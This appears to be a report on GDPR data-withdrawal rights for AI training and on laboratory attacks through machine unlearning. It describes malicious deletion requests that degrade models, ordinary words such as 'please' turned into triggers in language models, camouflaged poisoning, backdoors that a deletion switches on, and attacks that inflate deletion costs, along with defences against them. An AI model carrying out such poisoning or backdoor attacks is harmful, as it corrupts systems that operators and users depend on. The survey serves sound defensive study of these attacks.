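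Changes like these came mostly from negotiation. The regulator discussed about 180 AI products with companies between 2021 and 2025, and most of the discussions ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It took X, formerly Twitter, to court over the training of X's Grok chatbot. X agreed to permanently stop using European users' data for this and to delete the datasets (Simmons & Simmons, *DPC 2024 Annual Report*). The agreement protected all European users, including those who didn't know they had a right to object.

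Opponents of Meta's plan had less success in court. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training began. On a preliminary assessment, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no milder alternative that would be equally effective. They also gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. In August, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court dismissed an application by the Dutch foundation SOMI because the matter was no longer urgent.

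Meta's objection form still works, at least for some people. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes two Instagram users, in Britain and the EU, who said they had filled it in during October 2026 and received emails approving their objections. The form asks for a reason, as Article 21 does. When Cole, whose accounts are American, tried it with an internet connection routed through London and then Belgium, Meta replied that the form was available only in certain regions.

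If Meta approves objections this readily, there is little to gain from lying on the form, and an objector mainly withdraws their own posts. The training set can still include a friend's public photo of them, a comment that names them, or older posts that Meta trained on before they objected. The right may not cover a company's content at all, because the GDPR protects individuals. This became an issue in October 2026, when Meta changed its terms for business accounts to let itself use material from websites connected to those accounts. After protests, Meta postponed the change to 20 November and deleted the word "train", but Cole notes that the new wording still gives it a lot of freedom.

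Neither Meta nor the regulator appears to have published the number of objections. Meta was due to give the regulator a review in October 2025 of how well its safeguards were working, according to Privacy Daily's *Early Engagement with Firms on AI Training Can Lower Privacy Risks* (2025), but that does not seem to be public either. LinkedIn offers both a switch in its settings and a form, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*.

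These requests may soon involve more data. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, including messages from people who don't use the agents. They dropped these plans after Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026).

### What a mass withdrawal does to a model

If a campaign persuaded enough people to object, a model could become noticeably worse. Simulations suggest that this is difficult when the people who withdraw resemble those who stay. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) removed groups of users from collections of film ratings and measured how well a recommendation system worked without them. They concluded that such strikes could give the public leverage if many people took part. Vincent and Hecht later simulated users who gave their data to a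 competitor. In some cases, a small company could get 80% of the way to a larger company's best performance with data from only 20% of the larger company's users.

Language models learn from much more text, so a random loss matters less. Suppose a model's error in predicting the next word follows

*L* = *c* / *n*^0.1

where *n* is the amount of training text and *c* is a constant. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent close to 0.1 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If a tenth of the text disappears, the error rises by about 1%. If half disappears, it rises by about 7%.

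Fan and colleagues measured the effect of real withdrawals in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) by training models with and without web pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers. The models had 1.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Leaving the pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers reduced their knowledge of biomedicine.

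A withdrawal therefore has most effect when the people or publishers taking part hold most of the material on a subject. If a tenth of Meta's European users objected at random, the next model would hardly change. But if that tenth included nearly everyone who posts in Maltese, the model might lose much of its ability to write Maltese as people use it online, and Maltese speakers who had not objected would get a worse service.

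## Laboratory attacks: deletion requests that damage a model

When honest people withdraw their data at random, a large model hardly changes, but a malicious request can do far more harm. In one experiment, a request to forget ten pictures ruined an image classifier trained on tens of thousands. The attacker had altered the pictures slightly, and the unlearning method did not check them against the training set. Researchers later damaged language models, in some cases with requests that contained nothing false. All these attacks require an operator that changes a model's weights on request, which no commercial AI service appears to do yet.

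### How gradient ascent forgets

A classifier's *loss* on an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the right answer. For a picture of a cat, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. Training changes the weights, written *θ*, in small steps that reduce the loss.

*Gradient ascent* reverses this for the forget set:

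*θ*(new) = *θ* + *η* ∇*L*(forget set; *θ*)

Here ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. The model becomes worse at exactly the items it should forget. For a text, the loss is a sum over its words:

*L*(*x*; *θ*) = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier words; *θ*)

Gradient ascent takes little compute because it needs only the forget set and a few steps. Gradient-based methods are the most widely used way to make large language models forget, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

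Gradient ascent also affects more than the examples being unlearned. All the examples share the same weights, so a step that worsens the answer on one picture changes the answers on others. The loss has no upper limit, so the formula provides no stopping point. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) describes gradient ascent as severely prone to excessive unlearning, which harms the whole model even when nobody is attacking it. Two common variants are designed to limit this damage. One also trains the model on the retain set, and the other penalises any change in its answers there.

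### The unchecked assumption

Gradient ascent is supposed to undo part of what a model learned from an example, which makes sense only if the example was in the training set. Definitions of unlearning include this condition, but researchers had rarely asked what happens when someone requests deletion of data the model was never trained on. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unlearn and Burn*.

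If the model never learned from the submitted item, there is nothing to undo, and the step simply moves the weights in a direction that the requester chose. An attacker can therefore search for the request that does most harm to everything else:

maximise *L*(retain set; *U*(*θ*, *X*)) over *X*

To build the submitted forget set *X*, the attacker starts with real training images, simulates their removal with the unlearning procedure *U*, measures how much the loss on the retain set rises, and adjusts the pixels to make it rise further.

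Huang and colleagues also prove that such requests exist for a very simple model. Each record is a list of numbers *x* with a label *y* of +1 or −1, and the model is the sum of *y* × *x* over all records. To delete a genuine record, the operator subtracts its *y* × *x*, which gives exactly the model that retraining without it would have produced. But if the requester submits *x* + *δ* instead of *x*, the result differs from that model by −*y* × *δ*.

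Each leftover is small, but the attacker can point them all in the same harmful direction. Suppose the model has 100 records, each of length about 1, and the attacker requests the deletion of 19 of them after altering each by half its length. The leftovers add up to 19 × 0.5 = 9.5. The 81 retained records point in almost unrelated directions, so their sum has a length of only about √81 = 9. The leftovers outweigh it and reverse the model, which now misclassifies every retained record. The proof assumes random data with many more features than records, so it explains why an attack is possible but doesn't predict how a neural network will behave.

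### Ten altered pictures

The main experiments used two image classifiers. One sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, and the other worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Huang and colleagues used gradient ascent to try to make each one forget 10, 20, 50 or 100 images. Honest requests of these sizes did little harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on new images stayed at about 87% or 88%.

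When the attacker had full access to the model, the altered requests reduced accuracy on new images to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and 0.4% on ImageNet. The changes to the images in the requests were barely visible.

Huang and colleagues repeated the attack without access to the model's weights and reported accuracy as low as 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on retained images, in percentage points, compared with an honest request of the same size.

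| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, full access | ImageNet, full access | CIFAR-10, no access to weights | ImageNet, no access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 27.0 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 15.6 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 11.9 | 26.4 |

The 8.5% figure for CIFAR-10 does not fit the detailed results. The largest fall reported there on new images, without access to the weights, is 38 points, which would leave accuracy at about 49%. That is still serious damage from ten pictures. Without access to the weights, larger requests mostly worked less well, because the attacker had to find good changes to many more pixels by trial and error.

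The attacker could also choose what to damage. In a targeted version on CIFAR-10, the model lost most of its accuracy on one category but less than ten points on the others.

Some of the attacker's advantages were unnecessary. Requests designed for one variant of gradient ascent worked about as well against the others. Requests designed using a separate classifier that the researchers had trained lowered the target classifier's accuracy by 48 points on average with ten images, but by under four points with 100. Even random pixels, adjusted in the same way, lowered accuracy by up to 67 points, although a basic check would probably have caught them.

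### Six checks that failed

An operator could compare each submitted image with the training set, but it can't insist on a perfect match, because an honest person may have only a copy that a phone or website has compressed. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a check that would accept compressed copies and reject malicious images.

They tried six ways to compare images. Four used image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet), which are short fingerprints that change little when a picture changes little. The fifth, LPIPS, used a neural network to estimate how similar two images look. The sixth measured the distance between the images pixel by pixel.

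The researchers scored each check by how often it rated a malicious image as more suspicious than a harmless copy. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker could alter the images freely. When the attacker kept the changes small, the attack became slightly weaker, but most of the checks fell well below 0.5. The malicious images were then closer to the originals than the compressed copies were, so no threshold could have accepted the honest requests and blocked the attack. LPIPS, which had been very good against the unrestricted attack, became the weakest of the six checks.

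An operator that keeps its training images can defend itself better by unlearning the stored image closest to the submitted one, so that altered pixels never reach the model. But the requester still chooses which images to submit. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images, and unlearning the worst set left the model wrong on 30.9% of the retained images, compared with 3.8% for a normal set. An attacker would have to own those ten images, or control the accounts of the people who did, and would need a way to test thousands of combinations first.

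The choice of images mattered much less when Huang and colleagues retrained from scratch without them. It made only a slight difference, which grew with the size of the set. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, found that image classifiers lost a negligible amount of accuracy when retrained, even with a random 30% of the training data removed. With SISA, which retrains only the sub-models trained on the deleted data, accuracy declined steadily as they removed more.

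### Unlearning as a service

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier warning than *Unlearn and Burn*. It considered a company that hosts a model on a cloud server for its developer. To protect contributors' privacy, the server holds no training data, so a contributor who wants to withdraw must upload the items to be unlearned, and the server has no original copies to compare them with.

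Hu and colleagues call the resulting harm *over-unlearning*, in which the model loses more than it would have from unlearning the genuine items. Their attacker sees only the probabilities the model assigns to each category, as an ordinary customer might. The simpler of their two methods blends another category into the submitted pictures, such as a faint cat in a photograph of an aeroplane. It reduced the model's accuracy on cats in CIFAR-10 by up to 8.1 points but had no effect on two harder datasets.

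The stronger method changes each picture slightly until the model is almost unsure what it shows. These borderline pictures have the most influence on the boundary the model draws between categories, so unlearning them shifts that boundary. Before any request, the CIFAR-10 model recognised 87.8% of aeroplanes. After honest unlearning of a tenth of the aeroplane pictures, it recognised 81.7%, and after unlearning altered versions of the same pictures, about 29.5%. Unlearning altered versions of half the aeroplane pictures reduced the figure to around 2%.

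The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. Of the 878 test aeroplanes that the model had originally recognised, it mistook five for cats after an honest request to delete half of the aeroplane pictures, and 378 after a request designed to cause that mistake.

The damage was narrower than in *Unlearn and Burn*. The model's overall accuracy fell by at most 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The attacker also needed hundreds or thousands of pictures, compared with ten for Huang and colleagues. But Hu's attacker did not have to simulate the unlearning, so this attack is the more realistic threat to a hosted model.

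### Requests that turn ordinary words into triggers

Language models fail differently. Research on unlearning has found that a language model often keeps the information it was meant to forget and learns to treat it as a signal to respond that it doesn't know or to make something up. The signal can also affect how the model handles the rest of a prompt. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented book, *Watermelon on the Moon*. If a user asks who wrote the book and also where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail to answer either question.

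The loss function does not distinguish the words that should trigger forgetting from the ordinary words around them. Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of each word given the words before it. Only "The author of" comes before "Watermelon", so the model learns to associate those common words with forgetting.

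Ren and colleagues exploited this by rewording some of the questions in a deletion request to include "please". The additions made up about 2% of the text. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer they contained.

Before any unlearning, Llama scored 0.94 on questions about things it should still know. An honest request to forget a tenth of the TOFU data reduced this to 0.70. After the doctored request, Llama scored 0.75 on the ordinary questions, but only 0.16 when the same questions included "please", compared with 0.68 after the honest request. Mistral scored 0.06 on the questions with "please" after the doctored request and 0.41 after the honest one. A method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" instead of using gradient ascent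 on the forget set was also vulnerable.

A developer that tested its model only on questions without "please" would have seen nothing wrong. This makes the attack more worrying than its average scores suggest, because users who write "please" would get the bad answers.

### Wrong answers with convincing reasons

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps users spot mistakes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues looked for deletion requests that would make such a model give a wrong answer and a plausible argument for it (*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, 2026). They trained two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to judge whether short texts were positive or negative, then made them unlearn between 1% and 5% of that training data.

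In one version of the attack, the requester only chose which genuine records to withdraw. In the other, they added a short string of text to each record. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer was wrong and another AI model rated the reasoning as supporting that answer. Both versions succeeded more often than random deletions of the same size. When the models unlearned 5% of the data, attacks using the altered records succeeded about three times as often as those using records with random additions. In one example, the model labelled a negative text as positive and quoted the word "superior" from it as evidence.

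The attack also worked when the researchers built it with a different model and a different dataset. For two of the pairings, its success rate was 85% to 94% of the best rate in the comparison, which doesn't mean that 85% to 94% of the answers were wrong. The test covered only 20 target texts that the model had originally judged correctly, so it is weak evidence of how often a whole service would go wrong.

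### Damage to a subject that nobody named

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used no altered data in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. A language model represents far more subjects than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. Even unrelated subjects can overlap, so if a brand and a medical term happen to share a direction, unlearning the brand can damage the model's stored information about the medical term.

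The attacker first measures which subjects overlap with the target inside the model, then asks the operator to remove those subjects. Every request appears correct, and the operator concludes that the removal succeeded because they check only the subjects named in the request.

Li and colleagues chose their requests from 100,000 real subjects in the database Wikidata. They aimed to damage models' knowledge of general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. After the requests were carried out by gradient ascent, Llama 3.1's score on demographic groups fell from 0.85 to 0.28, although no request had named a demographic group. Damage to models from the Qwen family was smaller. Averaged over all the tests, scores fell by 0.33 on the targeted knowledge and by 0.08 on unrelated subjects. Random requests of the same size lowered scores on the targeted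 knowledge by only 0.05, which is good evidence that the overlap between the requests and that knowledge caused the damage.

An attacker without access to the model's internals could measure the overlap in a related model instead. For the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using a related model with 3 billion produced a loss of 0.09 to 0.17, and using one with 14 billion sometimes worked better than direct access. Not every subject was exposed. With the full pool of 100,000 subjects, Li and colleagues found suitable requests for 86 targets in the demographic dataset and 1,069 in the medical one.

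Honest people could cause the same damage by accident, and the operator would have no wrongdoing to detect.

### Defences and what they cost

Ren and colleagues add a term to the unlearning objective:

minimise *L*(unlearning) + *η* × *L*(right answer to *x* | forget prompt + *x*)

Here *x* is an ordinary question, and *η* sets the weight of the new term. The operator places a prompt from the forget set in front of the question and trains the model to answer it anyway. The model learns that the signal applies only to the forgotten subject, so the operator does not have to work out which words an attacker chose. With Llama and a tenth of the data, this raised the score on questions with "please" from 0.16 to 0.68, the same score as after an honest request.

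However, the model also forgot less. Its score on the material it was supposed to forget rose from 0.01 to 0.20. On Mistral, the defence reversed less than half of the drop in score, reaching 0.22, compared with 0.41 after an honest request.

Two standard protections against poisoned data worked poorly in the same tests. Extra training on clean data brought back some of the forgotten material, and on Mistral it recovered little of the lost ability. Removing the most unusual items from the request left Llama at 0.34, because the reworded questions look natural.

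Li and colleagues' defence protects only subjects that the operator has listed in advance. Before unlearning, the operator checks which listed subjects overlap with the request. Afterwards, it retrains the model on those subjects while suppressing the requested ones and separating the two groups inside the model. In one test, this restored Llama's score on general facts from 0.50 to 0.80, close to the original 0.84. But the score on the removed subjects also rose, from 0.38 to 0.59, so the deletion was weaker.

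Jasiorski and colleagues propose *healing*, in which the operator holds some data back from training and, when someone withdraws a record, trains the model on the most similar spare one. The operator must give up some training data or collect more, and the researchers found that the benefit varied. They acknowledge a paradox, since the spare record brings back some properties of the deleted one. If it is similar enough to repair the damage fully, the person who withdrew the record may reasonably question whether the deletion achieved anything.

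Another approach, in *SAUL* (2026), limits accidental damage by ending the pressure to forget once the model meets a set target. If the target is too high, the model can still lose related knowledge, and if it is too low, someone may be able to recover the information.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that the requester supply only a name and the operator choose the text used for unlearning. Requesters could then no longer hide "please" in a request or alter the pixels of a picture, but the operator would have to work out the right scope for each person. The change would not stop the attack by Li and colleagues, which needs only a list of names.

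### What a real attacker would need

| Study | What the requester needs | How much the model forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The weights, or repeated measurements of the damage from trial deletions | 10 to 100 images |
| Hu and colleagues | The model's predicted probabilities and their own training images | 10% to 50% of one category |
| Ren and colleagues | Control over the wording of the request | 5% or 10% of the test dataset |
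| Chen and colleagues | The model and its training data, or close substitutes | 1% to 5% of the data in the main tests |
| Li and colleagues | The weights, or a related model, and many subjects they may remove | One to 16 subjects per target in the tests |

The version of Huang's attack that doesn't need the model's weights is hard to use in practice. The attacker must learn how the model performs after each of many trial deletions, and few operators would unlearn the same pictures hundreds of times at a stranger's request. An attacker would more plausibly practise on a copy of the model, as in the tests on a separate classifier, and accept weaker results.

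The share of data required is a bigger obstacle to attacks on language models. No ordinary person owns 5% of the data behind a commercial chatbot. An organisation might supply that much of a smaller dataset, such as a hospital that trains a specialised model with three partners. Data protection law also lets people make demands only about their own personal data. Someone who wanted to remove 16 unrelated subjects would need accomplices, false identities or an operator that accepts requests about anything.

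Operators also receive many requests at once. Jasiorski and colleagues point out that honest requests could strengthen an attack or cancel it out, and that nobody has studied this properly. An operator can test the new model before it replaces the old one. If accuracy fell to 3.6%, the operator would notice and could keep the old version. Attacks that leave most answers intact, such as Ren's, are more likely to pass such a test.

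The evidence covers gradient ascent and related methods that adjust existing weights. Retraining from scratch is much safer, so most of the risk comes from the methods that need the least computation.

Huang and colleagues rated the immediate danger as low in October 2024 because operators had not yet widely deployed unlearning. *SAUL*, from August 2026, still refers to "future deployments". Hu and colleagues mention a Google Analytics tool for deleting users' data as a possible pattern for unlearning services, but it removes records from a database and does not change models. In 2021, the FTC made the photo storage company Ever delete entire models that it had trained on users' data, which left nothing for a malicious request to distort.

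A regulator could create such a channel. noyb's complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen asks for OpenAI to fine-tune its model until its answers about him are accurate, which would change the weights at one person's request. The attacks that depend on altered data would still fail if OpenAI chose the training examples itself.

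## Laboratory attacks: planting data and then withdrawing it

Someone who contributes training data can sabotage a model with a truthful deletion request. They plant two sets of records whose effects cancel, then ask the operator to delete one set, which leaves the other active. Retraining the model from scratch without the deleted records does not stop this. In experiments, attackers who supplied between 1% and 4% of an image classifier's training data could make it misbehave after a deletion, often with little loss of overall accuracy. In a related attack, the planted records make deletion require much more computation, about ten times as much in one test. Nobody appears to have documented either attack outside a laboratory.

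### Two sets of records that cancel out

Suppose a social media platform trains a filter on posts that contain a certain phrase. The filter adds 1 for every training post labelled safe, subtracts 1 for every one labelled unsafe, and allows new posts with the phrase if the total is above zero. A contributor adds 50 posts labelled safe and 50 labelled unsafe, and later withdraws the unsafe ones.

| Training data | Safe posts | Unsafe posts | Total | Decision |
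|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest posts only | 10 | 30 | −20 | Block |
| Honest posts and both planted sets | 60 | 80 | −20 | Block |
| After the withdrawal | 60 | 30 | +30 | Allow |

Tests before launch would find nothing wrong, because the planted sets leave the total unchanged. After the withdrawal, an operator that retrains from scratch gets +30, the correct result for the remaining data.

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced this attack as *camouflaged poisoning*. It shows that an attacker can exactly cancel the effect of the harmful records on a simple two-category model by submitting each one again with the opposite label. An operator could catch this by looking for items that appear with both labels, so the main experiments used correctly labelled pictures with changes too small for a person to notice.

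The camouflage lets the attacker choose when the attack begins, whereas ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the operator deploys the model. In an example from *Hidden Poison*, the attacker poisons a platform's filter to let through a compromising picture of a politician, then withdraws the camouflage just before an election.

The attack only requires the operator to delete the withdrawn records from its stored files and train its next model on the rest. The operator doesn't have to change a finished model on request, so this attack is easier to imagine in practice than the altered requests that Huang and colleagues tested. But the next model may have a different design and much new data, and either could make the attack fail.

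### One picture, misclassified on cue

Di and colleagues tried to make a classifier mislabel one picture. An attempt succeeded only if the model labelled the picture correctly while the camouflage was in the training data and wrongly after retraining without it.

In one experiment, researchers planted 300 harmful and 300 camouflage pictures among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so each set made up 0.6% of the total. Across six types of neural network, 14 of 30 attempts succeeded in full, ranging from four of five on one network to one of five on two others. Overall accuracy fell by at most about a third of a percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

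An attacker can improve these odds by rehearsing on their own computer and planting only a version that worked there. If one attempt in five succeeds, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89%. However, the rehearsal must resemble the operator's training, and the attacker in the main tests knew the type of model.

Adding camouflage did little to weaken the attack. When Di and colleagues made 2% of the data harmful pictures, the model mislabelled the target in 83% of trials. When they split that 2% equally between harmful and camouflage pictures, the rate was still 83%, and the camouflage hid the effect in 80% of those cases.

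The attack was weaker on two sets of larger photographs, where the planted pictures made up about 13% of the training data. Between 20% and 38% of attempts succeeded, and the model's accuracy shifted by up to seven points.

### Backdoors that a deletion switches on

A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave whenever an input contains a particular *trigger*, such as a faint pattern in a picture. It is more useful to an attacker than getting one picture mislabelled, because they can add the trigger to any picture.

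In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to create a backdoor. In the first, the attacker contributes only genuine pictures, works out which of them to withdraw, and looks for a trigger that will work on the resulting model. In the second, the attacker marks a few pictures with a trigger of their choice and later withdraws some of their other pictures to strengthen the trigger's effect.

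The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for an unlearning method that adjusts the existing weights. The success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that the model put in the attacker's chosen category. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 91% before any deletion.

| Attack | Share of training data the attacker held | Share deleted | Success rate | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
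| Nothing planted | 10% | 2.1% | 72% | 87% |
| Nothing planted | 50% | 4.1% | 92% | 79% |
| Trigger planted in 1% of the data | 10% | 1.6% | 58% | 86% |
| Trigger planted in 1% of the data | 50% | 3.9% | 86% | 79% |

When the attacker planted nothing, deleting the same number of randomly chosen pictures succeeded only about 2% of the time, so the choice of pictures and trigger mattered. The planted trigger already worked on 37% of pictures before any deletion, so it was not fully hidden. An attacker who holds 10% of the data is unusual, and one who holds half could do harm in many simpler ways.

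Attackers who could only query the model did less well. They held 40% of the data and practised on an imitation of the model. Their success rate was 22% to 65% with nothing planted and 49% to 77% with a planted trigger.

### What later experiments confirmed and weakened

Later attacks combined backdoors with camouflage. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) planted camouflage data that kept a backdoor inactive, then withdrew that data in stages. The attack worked against both exact retraining and SISA, which retrains only the sub-models affected by a deletion.

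Researchers have disagreed about how much the attacker must know. Hu and colleagues argued in 2023 that users of a commercially hosted model lack the resources for camouflaged attacks. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) weakened that argument by describing an attack in which the attacker prepares both sets of records without access to the provider's model.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker may delete. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, used no camouflage and instead withdrew clean data to strengthen a faint backdoor. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that some of this data was not the attacker's own. In their attack, every planted picture keeps its correct label, and the attacker can withdraw only records that the attacker submitted and the operator used in training.

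Zhao and colleagues planted a trigger in 1% of the data and camouflage in 3%, then withdrew 250 pictures (0.5% of CIFAR-10). They compared their attack with earlier ones, including UBA-Inf (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024). The figures are success rates before and after the deletion.

| Attack | SISA | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 9% → 89% | 13% → 88% |
| UBA-Inf | 15% → 89% | 17% → 54% |
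| Arazzi and colleagues, original version | 14% → 83% | 23% → 42% |
| Arazzi and colleagues, only records used in training | 16% → 77% | 21% → 39% |

All the attacks worked well against SISA, which retrains properly, but the older ones were much less effective against gradient ascent. Zhao and colleagues adapted the older attacks to their own rules, which may have put those attacks at a disadvantage. With their own attack, gradient ascent also reduced the model's accuracy from 93% to 83%, while SISA reduced it by less than a percentage point. They report a comparable loss when they removed the same number of clean pictures, so the unlearning method probably caused most of the drop.

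Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, extended the idea to software that learns to control a machine from recorded runs. They tested two simulated walking robots with three training methods each. A brief trigger reduced the robots' scores by 10% on average before the deletion, and the loss was 23 percentage points larger afterwards. Deleting the same number of ordinary runs had a much smaller effect. The concealment failed in one of the six cases, where the trigger already reduced the score by 26% before the deletion.

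An attacker can also use the backdoor first and withdraw the planted data afterwards, as in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), so that an investigator who later examines the model finds less to explain what happened. The erasure then damages the audit trail as well as the training data.

Researchers showed in 2025 that backdoors can also survive unlearning in language models, but in that work the attacker carries out the unlearning rather than requesting it.

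### Making deletion expensive

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) describes an attacker who wants to waste the operator's computing power. The attack targets *certified removal*, a form of approximate unlearning that mathematically guarantees the updated model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one.

The operator adds random noise during training and then handles each deletion with a quick update to the weights. Every update leaves a small error, which the noise hides as long as the errors do not add up to too much. The operator therefore keeps a running upper limit on the total error, *β*. After each deletion it calculates

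*β*(new) = *β* + *γ* ‖*X*‖ ‖Δ*θ*‖ ‖*X*Δ*θ*‖

Here *X* is the table of remaining records, Δ*θ* is the change in the weights, *γ* is a constant that depends on the loss function, and the bars measure size. The operator must retrain from scratch when

*β* > *σε* / √(2 ln(3/(2*δ*)))

where *σ* is the amount of noise, and *ε* and *δ* set how closely the result must resemble a retrained model. With the main settings (*σ* = 10, *ε* = 1, *δ* = 0.0001), the threshold is about 2.3. Retraining resets *β* to zero.

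The attacker plants records whose removal requires a large Δ*θ*. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, the operator could delete an average of 132 ordinary records before having to retrain the model, but only about eight planted ones. Each ordinary deletion therefore used about 0.017 of the total allowance of 2.3, and each planted one used about 0.28.

| Data | Deletions before the first retraining: ordinary → planted | Share of 500 deletions that forced retraining: ordinary → planted |
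|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 to 9 | 72 → 19 | 1.3% → 4.4% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 132 → 8 | 0.7% → 7.7% |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 → 39 | 0.8% → 2.2% |
| Motion sensor readings | 42 → 9 | 2.4% → 9.4% |

In tests of the first retraining, the planted records made up less than 1% of the data and hardly changed the model's accuracy. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had only data similar to the operator's.

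In the designers' tests of the certified method, retraining took about a thousand times as long as a quick update. At that ratio, 500 ordinary deletions of 3s and 8s take as long as roughly 3,800 quick updates, and 500 deletions of planted data take as long as 39,000. Retraining for every request would take as long as 500,000. The attack makes deletion take about ten times as long, but certified removal is still about thirteen times faster than retraining each time.

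Marchant and colleagues compare this attack to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone keeps a server so busy that other people cannot use it. Flooding a server typically takes an enormous number of requests, whereas a few dozen valid deletions can cause many retrainings. But the attacker can withdraw each planted record only once, which limits the number of deletions.

The tests covered only logistic regression, a simple type of model. An operator can also make the model less sensitive to individual records by increasing regularisation, which keeps the model's weights small. With ten times as much regularisation, the first retraining came after 512 planted deletions instead of eight, but accuracy on the 3s and 8s fell from about 95% to 92%.

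### What exact retraining stops

A request to delete an altered picture that was never in the training set has no effect under exact retraining, because there is nothing to leave out. But exact retraining cannot protect against planted data, because the harmful records are in the retain set and no one has asked the operator to remove them.

| Attack | Exact retraining | Approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|
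| Altered items in the request | Stops it | Often vulnerable |
| Withdrawing camouflage | Carries it out faithfully | Carries it out, sometimes less effectively |
| Withdrawing genuine data to create a backdoor | Probably weakens it, but Liu and colleagues report no test | Vulnerable |
| Withdrawing planted data after using it | Removes its influence faithfully | Depends on how thorough the method is |
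| Forcing extra retraining | Every request is already expensive | Vulnerable if errors can trigger retraining |

The evidence on approximate methods and camouflage is mixed. Di and colleagues tried a method that subtracts the training updates that used the withdrawn records. The attack succeeded in two of five attempts, but the models were 15 to 19 points less accurate than a clean one, which an operator would notice. In three tests by Wang and colleagues, an approximate method produced 69% to 91% of the effect of exact retraining. Less thorough forgetting offers some accidental protection, but it also leaves more of an honest person's data in the model.

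Retraining may not repair a model even after someone discovers the attack. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) considered operators who had identified only some of the poisoned records. Retraining without those records removed only 41% of the poison's effect, because the ones they had missed put the trigger back. A method that searched the weights for the trigger's influence removed 94%.

### Screening, limits and batching

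Planted records with correct labels are hard to detect and reject on arrival. Di and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of planted pictures resembled those of clean ones, but accept that newer defences against the underlying poisoning method might work. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), none of the passive detectors tested could pick out harmless-looking pictures chosen for their strong influence on the model. Marchant and colleagues considered rejecting every record with a large influence, but this would also exclude some honest people's unusual data.

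The deletion request gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. Zhang and colleagues propose two checks that they found effective at recognising requests to remove camouflage. However, an operator that refuses a request flagged by these checks could be mistaken and deny an honest person their right to erasure.

An operator could instead delete the records a person asks it to delete and stop training on everything else that person contributed. Wang and colleagues note that their attack is impossible if a provider only deletes all of a contributor's data at once. An operator could not insist on this, because Article 17 lets people request the erasure of particular records, but the GDPR gives nobody a right to have their remaining data used for training. Excluding the remaining data would defeat an attacker with one account, though the operator would lose some useful data. An attacker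 with two accounts could plant the harmful records from one and the camouflage from the other.

Limits on each contributor have the same weakness. If a platform with 50,000 training pictures accepted at most 50 from each person, the main attack in *Hidden Poison* would need 12 accounts, the one by Zhao and colleagues would need 40, and holding 10% of the data would take 100. Needing that many accounts is a real obstacle if the platform verifies identities, but a small one if it requires only an email address. For text collected from the web, there may be no accounts to limit, and one person can publish on many sites.

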